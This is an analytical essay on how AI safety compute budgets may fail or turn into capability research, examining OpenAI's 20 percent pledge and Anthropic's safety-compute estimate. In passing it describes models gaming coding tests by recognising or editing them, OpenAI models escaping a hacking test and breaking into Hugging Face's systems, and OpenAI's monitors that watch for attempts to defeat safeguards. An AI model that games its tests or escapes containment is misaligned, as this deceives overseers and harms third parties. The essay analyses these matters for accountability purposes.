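# Safety compute budgets that end up funding capability research

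## What safety compute is and three ways it can fail to buy safety

Safety compute is the computing power that an AI company assigns, or says it assigns, to making its AI systems less likely to cause harm. Computing power is one of these companies' largest costs, and a promise stated in chips or dollars looks easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a safety programme in 2023, Anthropic has published a count of its own safety compute, and some writers have proposed a minimum share. These approaches rely on the assumption that compute labelled as safety makes AI systems safer. That compute could instead go to research that mainly improves model performance, either through mislabelling or through a series of honest choices. No public case proves that a company disguised such research as safety work, so much of the discussion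 concerns what could happen and whether outsiders would notice.

### What AI chips do in a company

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts often measure a company's stock in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip with a theoretical peak of almost 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, give or take half a million.

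Some of those chips serve customers by running a finished model to answer their questions. Others train models by adjusting each model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The rest run experiments, in which a researcher tries an idea for a better training recipe on a small model, compares the result with a control, and repeats the trial at a larger scale if it looks promising. Research compute includes training and experiments but not serving customers.

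OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leans further towards research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

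AI companies spend more of their research budgets on experiments than the usual picture of one giant training run suggests. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI and, at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The error bars are wide, but in each case most of the money went to trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Safety experiments draw on the same pool of chips. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, and a tenth of that would have roughly matched what the company spent on final training runs that year.

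A percentage means little until the company says what total it refers to. Ten percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would be $895 million, but ten percent of the part for research and internal use would be about $593 million. The total also depends on whether it includes the chips that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this choice may shift a lab's figure by 10 to 25 percent. It also matters whether compute is measured in dollars or operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, because jobs fail and people stop to debug, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to yield fewer operations. A safety programme that consisted mostly of small experiments would therefore look bigger in dollars than in operations.

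### Why one job can belong to both categories

Capability research is work whose main result is that models perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. Safety research is work that aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Because the first definition is based on results and the second on aims, a single job can meet both.

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. The model may learn to cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by editing the tests, without solving the underlying problem. So the company uses more chip-hours on a training run that penalises the cheating. A safety researcher wants that run because a system that games its instructions in small matters might do so in large ones, where people could fail to notice. The product team wants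 it too, because customers pay for programs that work. The company could accurately describe the same run as spending on safety or on product improvement.

Whoever counts the compute needs an attribution rule to decide which category each job falls into. A company could classify jobs by the team that launched them, so the coding run's category would depend on which team started it. It could go by stated purpose, but then both teams could claim the run. Or it could wait and go by the result, which takes more tests and compute.

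*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) explains why safety and capability overlap more in AI than in ordinary computing, where engineers can usually tell a faster program from a more secure one. More capable AI systems have fewer random accidents but could do more damage if misused. Systems that fit human preferences better may avoid hazardous behaviour, but they may also be far more capable, since people prefer intelligent assistants. The paper therefore looks for differential safety progress, meaning technical improvement that raises a system's safety properties disproportionately compared with its other properties. By that standard, the coding run counts as safety progress if cheating falls a great deal while the share of problems solved hardly changes, but not if cheating falls only because a stronger model can solve more problems without cheating.

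This is a demanding test, and someone responsible for a product already in use could fairly object that a run that improves honesty and skill equally still gives the public a model that cheats less. The gain in skill is a spillover, meaning a gain in capability from work done for safety. Whether it is a bonus or a drawback depends on whether faster progress in capability is itself dangerous, and people in the field disagree about that. Spillover alone doesn't show that anyone misspent a safety budget.

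### Non-delivery, relabelling and drift

Imagine a company with 1,000 units of research compute a month that promises 100 of them to safety.

Non-delivery means that the safety researchers don't get the 100 they were promised. They get 30, say, and the other 70 go to customers or to the next model. Outsiders see the promise but may not learn for years whether it was kept, because companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. They find out when staff complain or when a court case or stock-market filing makes documents public. A thin record of published safety research is only weak evidence of non-delivery, because companies keep much of their research private.

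A company can fail to deliver promised safety compute without intending to deceive anyone. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." When all work shares one pool of chips and paying customers are waiting, a manager has an understandable reason to borrow the safety team's chips for a busy week, and may have the same reason the next week. The company deceives only if it made the promise without meaning to keep it, or kept repeating it after the chips had gone elsewhere. Non-delivery should be the easiest of the three failures to check from inside the company, because job-scheduling software normally records which team used which chips.

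Such records would not expose relabelling. In this case, the company reports the full 100 units and the chips did run, but 70 of those units went to jobs it would otherwise have run as model development, with the same settings and staff. The coding run could easily be one of them. An outsider would see the safety share rise, while total research compute, the research staff and the resulting models would look the same as they would have without the relabelling. A sudden rise soon after a new rule or public target would be suspicious, but a company that corrected an earlier undercount of its safety work would show the same rise.

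Companies have an incentive to deliberately relabel capability work as safety work wherever meeting a safety target brings praise, money or legal permission. An engineer filling in a form in good faith can produce the same result if the attribution rule counts anything "relevant to safety". The test is whether the company would have run the job if the safety category had not existed. Only people inside the company can answer that, and they may honestly disagree about work like the coding run.

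In drift, the safety team receives all 100 units and spends them on new projects, but over time it tends to renew the projects that also improve the product. Those projects have measurable results and support from other departments. A project that studies, for instance, whether a future model might conceal its aims has neither, and may have no clear result for years. Suppose half the budget starts out in projects with little commercial payoff, and every quarter a tenth of what remains there moves to projects with more. After two years, the projects with little payoff receive only about 22 percent of the budget, even though no single decision moved more than 5 of the 100 units.

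An outsider would see a steady total and truthful labels, and would have to read several years of the team's publications to notice that the subjects had changed. This can happen without any deception. Some of those responsible would defend the outcome by arguing that companies tend to deploy the safety methods that make products better, and that a method no company deploys protects nobody. That is a good argument for any single project, but a weaker one for the whole budget, because a company has commercial reasons to fund product-improving work anyway, while the projects that lost out may have had no other source of chips.

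In the last two cases the company publishes the same figure, 100 units, as a company that kept its promise in full.

### The two meanings of safetywashing

Critics who suspect any of this often call it "safetywashing". The word is modeled on "greenwashing", a term coined with hotels in mind that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. In its older sense, safetywashing means publicity with little safety work behind it. A company advertises its concern for safety, and perhaps sets up a safety team and shows it to journalists, but gives the team little power or few resources.

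Ren and colleagues use the word differently, for capability gains that a company or researcher presents as safety gains, "intentionally or not". In 2024 they examined safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to report how safe a model is, and found that many of the scores rose with general capability. A developer could train a larger model, see its score on such a benchmark improve, and announce progress on safety.

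A company can safetywash in one sense without doing so in the other. If it publicly promises chips to a safety team and then withholds them, it has safetywashed in the older sense, even if it has not presented any capability gain as safety progress. A company with a large and sincere safety programme may still safetywash in the sense of Ren and colleagues by citing the wrong benchmark. Relabelled compute can fit both senses. Drift fits the newer one if the company advertises the results as safety progress, but may fit neither if it describes the projects accurately.

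People who use the older sense also disagree about intent. Some think safetywashing must be deliberate, so "accidental safetywashing" makes no sense; others answer that most greenwashing isn't consciously planned either. A more basic complaint about the word is that researchers have not agreed on the right approach to AI safety, whereas an inspector can measure a factory's emissions. A critic can therefore accuse anyone whose approach differs from his own. Someone who worries about discrimination by today's systems and someone who worries about human extinction may each see the other's safety budget as safetywashing. The narrower terms are more useful for compute budgets because each can be checked against a particular kind of evidence: non-delivery against records of chip use, relabelling against earlier plans, and drift against the projects' results.

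### When agents run the experiments

Until recently, the limit on a safety team's research was its people. Someone had to think of each experiment, write the code, wait for the run and interpret the output, so doubling a team's chips would not have doubled its research. AI agents change this. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, writing code, launching jobs and reading the results. An automated researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. Because agents run on chips, more compute allows for more automated researchers as well as more experiments.

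In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work that Anthropic measured. The figure is a self-assessment, because Anthropic created the index from its own internal records, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in six months.

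When AI agents do most of the work in a safety programme, a company that withholds promised compute also withholds most of the programme's labour. In a safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, a company that promised $1 million of compute and delivered half would withhold about 22,000 agent-hours. Other projects will cost more or less, and an hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of an experienced researcher's.

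*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the shift through the capital share of research spending, roughly the part that goes to equipment and compute rather than salaries. It leaves open whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. If it does, a fixed safety share of compute would produce a shrinking share of research progress.

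Safety research still needs people as well as compute. The Decoder reports that human review of code is already the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and more chips can't relieve a shortage of people able to judge whether an agent's result is sound. Anthropic counted about 6 percent of its research compute as safety work in one week of July 2026. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company cautions that compute measures the investment imperfectly because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. That caution matters less as agents take over more of the work. Outsiders have little evidence about automated AI research. Almost all of it comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

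## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and its changing meaning

OpenAI made its pledge on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post announcing its new Superalignment research team. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The team aimed to find a way for people to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much smarter than humans. Developers at the time steered their models largely by having people judge their answers, but Leike and Sutskever argued in the post that people could not reliably supervise a system far smarter than themselves. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

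Even Leike soon shortened the pledge, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The original, longer wording commits OpenAI to much less.

### What the 2023 wording covered

The 20 percent refers to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI did not define "secured", which could mean only installed chips or also chips under contract for delivery years later. Including those contracts could make the total much larger. Under either definition, the pledge did not require OpenAI to give the safety effort any of the compute it secured after the announcement.

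The time period is harder to interpret. "Compute" can mean the chips or the work they do. OpenAI may have meant that it would devote a fifth of its 2023 chips to the problem for all four years, or that it would provide a fixed number of chip-hours, which it could spread evenly or save for the end.

The post was more definite about the compute's purpose, which was superintelligence alignment, meaning methods for making a superintelligent system follow human intent. OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised the whole 20 percent to one team. Leike and Sutskever described the team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and several other risks. So a reader in 2023 had little reason to think that screening ChatGPT's answers would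 count towards the 20 percent.

Even this narrow purpose left room for capability research. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute. A system that can do alignment research at that level can probably do a lot of other AI research too. Three years later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and noted that such a system could also work on safety or alignment. If the Superalignment team had received its chips and carried out its plan, someone would have had to decide whether training the automated researcher counted as safety research, capability research or some of each. The pledge included no rule for making that decision.

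### A fixed amount in a growing company

A fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. Suppose a company has C chips on the day of its promise, and that the number doubles on each anniversary and stays level in between. The company then has C chips in the first year, 2C in the second, 4C in the third and 8C in the fourth. Over the four years it has 15C chip-years to use, where one chip-year is one chip running for a year.

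| What the company does | Start of year 1 | Start of year 2 | Start of year 3 | Start of year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 0.2C for all four years | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Spends 0.05C each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Spends 0.01C a year for three years, then 0.17C | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Gives 20% of whatever it has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

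The first three rows are all possible readings of OpenAI's wording. The last row is what many people would understand by "20 percent of compute". It comes to 3C chip-years, nearly four times as much as the first row and 15 times as much as the second or third.

Doubling is an assumption, and OpenAI has said only that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025. If the stock of compute tripled every year instead, the shares would fall faster, and the first row would be 20, 6.7, 2.2 and 0.7 percent.

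These figures make it hard to judge the pledge from a single percentage. In the example, a company that had kept a fifth of its original chips on superintelligence alignment for three full years would be giving the problem 2.5 percent of its compute in July 2026. An outsider who learned only that OpenAI's share was 2.5 percent might call the promise broken.

### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described the change as folding the researchers into its broader research arm.

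A few days after the resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 percent of the compute it had secured as of July 2023. The team's compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers can ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects, but the sources said that senior managers routinely turned the team's requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

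The same source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or "1% or 2%" for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The source gave the 1 or 2 percent only as an example of a possible schedule, and Kahn gives no figure for what the team received.

These accounts warrant caution. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company, and people who worked with a team that lost its budget fights may describe those fights one-sidedly. But Leike complained under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and five of the sources supported his complaint. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

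The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, and the sources said nobody else on the team had the standing to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said the problems had been there from the start. In both accounts, the team had to compete for chips every quarter like any other, and managers were not bound to reserve any for it.

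The accounts rule out the first row of the table, at least if the team's share was most of the compute OpenAI used on the problem. A fifth of the company's July 2023 chips, kept on superintelligence alignment, would easily have exceeded what the sources described. The accounts cannot rule out 5 percent a year, because nobody has published how many chip-hours the team used.

They also can't rule out a schedule that left most of the compute until the end. Such a schedule would have made some sense, because the team meant to build its automated researcher first and scale up afterwards, so it would have needed the most chips late in the four years. But if OpenAI had such a schedule, it apparently never told the people who were supposed to carry it out, and it closed the team with more than three years left.

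### From superintelligence to safety across the company

In July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it did dedicate.

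The senators cited the 2023 announcement in a footnote, but their paraphrase left out superintelligence and the words "secured to date". OpenAI could therefore answer yes to their question without addressing the pledge's original purpose.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised his answer as a promise to keep allocating 20 percent of the company's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon himself was more careful about the total, referring to resources that OpenAI "had secured", but he loosened the purpose to "AI safety" and the four years to "a multi-year period". He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just for a specific team.

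Altman repeated the promise on social media the next day. In his post, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company." He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported it as a pledge of at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, which is how most readers would take it. On that reading, Altman had promised the amount in the last row of the table, much more than OpenAI promised in its 2023 post. He had also made the promise much easier to keep, because far more of the company's work would count.

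Kwon had a point about the team, since OpenAI wrote in its 2023 post that it expected many teams to contribute. But that contribution was to superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI could have said in 2024 that other teams were using the compute for that purpose. Instead, Kwon and Altman replaced the purpose with a broader one and presented it as the original.

A broader purpose lets the company count more of its work toward the pledge. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and has pledged 200. It spends 20 units on research into controlling superintelligence, 30 on testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, 90 on training its chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 60 on filters that screen customers' messages. The same spending counts as 2 percent of its compute under the 2023 purpose and 20 percent under the 2024 purpose, fulfilling the pledge.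 The company would have done most of the newly counted work anyway, because it could hardly sell a chatbot without it.

The senators had asked about research, but Altman spoke of safety efforts, which can also include work that isn't research, such as the filters in the example. The filters run whenever a customer sends a message, so the compute they use grows with the number of customers, even if the company never starts another safety project.

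Neither Kwon nor Altman explained which jobs OpenAI counts, so the example shows what the new wording permits, not what the company did. It also differs from relabelling a capability project as safety work, because testing models for dangerous abilities is safety work by any ordinary definition, and the filters prevent real harm. But under the new wording, OpenAI could meet the pledge without providing the extra compute that the original seemed to offer on top of such work.

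The broader purpose also has arguments in its favor. Current models can do harm, and research on systems that do not exist yet may prove useless. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for close feedback and rigorous testing, with more attention to models under development than to theories about future ones. According to Kahn, they also wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". Someone who shares their view could reasonably prefer the 2024 promise. That would be a reason for OpenAI to announce a new commitment and explain why it had dropped the old one.

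### The 20 percent cost of monitoring

Another 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and expanding its monitoring of the rest, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

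The monitoring mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. During each attempt, the model runs much as it would for a customer, a process called inference. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use much more compute. The investigators search the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards. The system pages staff for the most serious alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

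OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, used tools. The company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as an added compute burden of 20 percent on aspects of training.

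The 20 percent monitoring figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge. The pledge was a share of the company's total compute, while monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by certain runs. If a company uses 1,000 units in total and monitors 250 units of inference, the monitoring takes 50 units, or 5 percent of the total. Even a company that ran only monitored inference would use just a sixth of its compute for monitoring. OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

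A company could report a lot of compute spent supervising capability training, so it matters whether that supervision counts as safety compute. The case for counting it is that the monitors exist only because the training is dangerous. A company that cared only about performance would switch them off and train faster, so the monitoring does well on the test for relabelling. It may also protect people more directly than a research paper does. A rule that credited a company for studying monitors but not for using them would create the wrong incentive.

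The case against counting monitoring as safety compute is that the amount rises with capability training. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning, it would roughly double its monitoring compute, and its reported safety compute would go up without anyone learning anything new about controlling AI systems. OpenAI also treats safeguards as a condition of going ahead. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. From that point of view, the monitors are part of making a frontier model, much as fire precautions are part of running a refinery. By then OpenAI was also monitoring its frontier models in most external deployments, so part of its monitoring compute now grows with sales. Some of what the monitors look for, such as data theft, could hurt OpenAI itself.

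The monitoring easily fits the broad 2024 purpose. Under the 2023 purpose, developing better monitors would have qualified, because Leike and Sutskever had listed the automated search for problematic behaviour among their research topics. Running finished monitors on every training job does much less to solve the problem they had set themselves. A company would avoid most of the dispute if it published the compute used for developing monitors and for running them separately, and gave the second amount as a percentage of the compute used for the training being monitored.

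Some of OpenAI's training in the same weeks is harder to classify. On July 20 the company shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Between that day and August 6 it ran reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models. OpenAI reports that most of them, measured by chips allocated, were meant to test safety and security improvements. That purpose makes them safety compute, but reinforcement learning on its most advanced models is also how OpenAI makes them more capable. The company does not say whether these runs improved the models' performance on their tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the runs also advanced capabilities. OpenAI disclosed the runs and their purpose itself, which suggests it was not trying to hide them.

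The same figures show how quickly OpenAI reassigns chips. On August 7, it placed further restrictions on Astra, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. If Astra-class work had been using 100 units, it would have lost about 59, while other models would have gained about 50 on top of roughly 290. Total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed therefore fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that compute remains valuable under new controls and will move to other uses in research. The Superalignment team had lost out to the same pressure in 2023 and 2024, when its requests competed with everything else the company could do with its chips.

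### Which failure the evidence shows

The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not deliver on its pledge. If it meant to keep a fifth of its 2023 chips on superintelligence alignment for four years, Kahn's sources indicate that it failed to do so from the first year. If it meant to use a fixed amount of compute by the end of that period, it has until July 2027, and nobody can yet say that it has broken the pledge. That defence is weak, however, because OpenAI turned down the researchers' requests and then closed their team.

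Kahn's sources do not say where the refused chips went. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", which suggests that some went to product work. Even if they all went to capability research, that would be non-delivery rather than relabelling, because nobody labelled the work as safety. No public list shows which jobs OpenAI counts towards the 20 percent. To show relabelling, an outsider would need such a list and evidence that OpenAI had planned some of those jobs as model development.

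The evidence for drift is even weaker. Drift takes a funded team making small decisions over several years, but this team lasted less than a year and had too few chips. The company's leaders chose to turn towards testing current models, and Altman and Brockman announced it openly.

OpenAI broadened the pledge's purpose in 2024, so it can now answer a question about superintelligence alignment with a total for all safety work. This makes non-delivery harder to establish, though it does not prove any of the three failures. Knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, and how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment would settle most of the matter.

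## Anthropic's count of its own safety compute

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by publishing an estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. The estimate appeared in a September 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, along with the claim that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research. They wrote the post to propose measurements that other AI companies could publish too. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the measurements cover the amount of research that AI systems lead, the oversight of AI agents, and the compute devoted to AI research.

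### One week in July

Mint reports that Anthropic measured a single week, from July 13 to July 20, 2026. Safety accounted for 6 percent of all the compute the company used for AI research and development that week, and about 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI systems drove themselves.

Anthropic did the counting itself. Globaia, an organisation that charts AI trends, reports that the company built the measuring tools for all the figures and relied partly on its own models to apply them. Work that helped capabilities as much as safety counted as capabilities work. The coding run that penalises a model for cheating on its tests would therefore add to the safety share only if it reduced cheating much more than it improved the model's programming.

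A company that wanted to hide capability research in its safety budget would count doubtful jobs as safety work. Anthropic's rule for mixed work does the opposite, which is some evidence that the company did not try to inflate this figure, which it describes as conservative, according to Business Today. But someone still has to judge how much a job helps safety and how much it helps capabilities, often before anyone knows the results. A low first figure could also be convenient later, because a company can raise its safety share by relaxing the rule, and counts made under different rules are not comparable.

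Judgments of this kind vary from person to person. For the 26 percent figure, Claude rated 378 kinds of research task on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full automation). Globaia reports that Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Two staff members who rated the same task matched exactly only 35 percent of the time. Globaia mentions no similar test of the safety labels. People would probably agree more often when choosing between two categories than among six levels, but they would still disagree about the mixed jobs. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

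The two percentages also imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the company's research compute that week, allowing for rounding. Suppose the company used 1,000 units of research compute, including 60 for safety. If AI-driven research used 250 units, 12 percent of that would be 30 units of safety work, and the other 30 safety units would be 4 percent of the remaining 750. If AI-driven research used 500 units, it would account for all 60 safety units and leave none for the rest. The safety share may have been higher in AI-driven research because that category excludes the largest training runs, which are capability work, but this is a guess.

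In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary made a different claim, that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". That wording presents a figure for all research and a figure for one part of it as the two ends of a range. It also replaces safety work in general with monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work and perhaps the hardest to classify.

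A single week can also be unusual. Suppose safety research uses a steady 60 units a week while the rest of the company's research varies. In a normal week, when research compute totals 1,000 units, safety's share is 6 percent. The share falls to 4 percent if a large training run raises the total to 1,500 units, and rises to 10 percent if the run ends early and the total drops to 600. Globaia says one week shows that the method works but does not establish a trend.

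### What the stock-market filing adds

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus, or S-1, for its planned stock-market listing. The S-1 does not list safety costs separately, but it does report the company's compute bill, which includes compute for safety.

Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. At least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, went to training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that went to safety, safety would make up about 4 percent of all compute spending, or $356 million over the half-year (nearly $14 million a week).

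These sums are rough. The $5.93 billion includes the company's internal use of Claude, some of which may have nothing to do with AI research, so the true base could be smaller. It could also be larger, because Anthropic's spending was growing fast and the sample week came after the half-year had ended. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that compute and infrastructure costs in the April to June quarter were four times as high as a year before.

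Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million in the half-year. This spending is hard to classify because free users aren't paying customers, but answering their questions isn't research either. Counting the full $640 million as research would add more to the research total than the estimated safety spending within it.

Anthropic has no chips reserved for safety, because all its work shares the same ones. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the compute as "a single, fungible pool". The same chip can train a model in the morning, run a safety experiment in the afternoon and serve customers overnight. A chip belongs to safety only while it runs a job that someone has labelled as safety work, so nobody could visit a data centre and count the safety chips.

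The chips are less interchangeable than that description suggests. Gan notes that the same filing includes a warning to investors that Anthropic may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Anthropic would give up the least by assigning such chips to safety research, since no other team would be waiting for them. A count of chip-hours would not distinguish them from chips taken from the company's next model.

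### Four rules applied to one week

The safety share depends heavily on the attribution rule. Suppose a hypothetical company uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week. Its safety teams use 60 units. Of these, 30 go to research that no product team would fund, such as studies of whether a future model might conceal its aims. The other 30 go to projects that a product team would also fund, such as a method for finding out why a model gives wrong answers. A separate group uses 40 units to run the evaluations that company policy requires before a release. Another 100 units go to reliability training, which makes models follow instructions and stop cheating on tests, and 50 go to monitoring AI agents while they work. The remaining 750 units go to everything else.

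| Jobs in the week | Units used | Unfunded-research rule | Safety-team rule | Teams-and-evaluations rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that no product team would fund | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Other jobs of the safety teams | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Evaluations required before release | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Reliability training | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring of agents | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
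| All other research and development | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Counted as safety** | **1,000** | **30 (3%)** | **60 (6%)** | **100 (10%)** | **250 (25%)** |

The unfunded-research rule counts only work that would not get chips without the safety budget. It rewards a company for paying for research that has no commercial sponsor, and it leaves little room for relabelling, because a job that would have run anyway does not count. Its weakness is that someone has to guess what a product team would have funded. It can also penalise success, because if a product team offers to pay for a method the safety teams developed, the method drops out of the count and the company's safety share falls.

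Under the safety-team rule, an employee can calculate the share in an afternoon from the records of which team launched each job. But the company could raise the count from 60 units to 160 by moving the people who do reliability training into the safety department, even if their jobs and managers stayed the same. And if the safety teams shifted all 60 units to projects that product managers like, the share would still be 6 percent.

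Adding the required evaluations to the count rewards testing, which protects the public if the company is willing to hold back a model that fails. It also ties the safety share to the release schedule. A company that released twice as many models and tested each one equally thoroughly would use 80 units on evaluations instead of 40. If the extra compute came from its other research, its safety share would rise from 10 to 14 percent because it was releasing models faster.

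The broad rule counts anything that makes the company's models safer in use, whatever the motive. This has some appeal, since customers who get an honest answer do not care which department paid for the training. But reliability training also makes a model sell, so a company gets safety credit for improving its product. The count also grows with capability training, as it does with OpenAI's monitoring. Most of the 250 units are work the company would have done without any safety budget.

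The invented week gives 6 percent under the safety-team rule, the same as Anthropic's estimate, but that doesn't mean Anthropic used this rule. The rule that Globaia describes, which counts mixed work as capabilities, doesn't match any of the four columns. It would exclude the reliability training and perhaps some of the safety teams' jobs. Required evaluations and monitoring do little to make a model more capable, so a literal reading of the rule would count them as safety, and the safety share would be 12 to 15 percent. If Anthropic treated them as an ordinary part of development, the share would be 3 to 6 percent.

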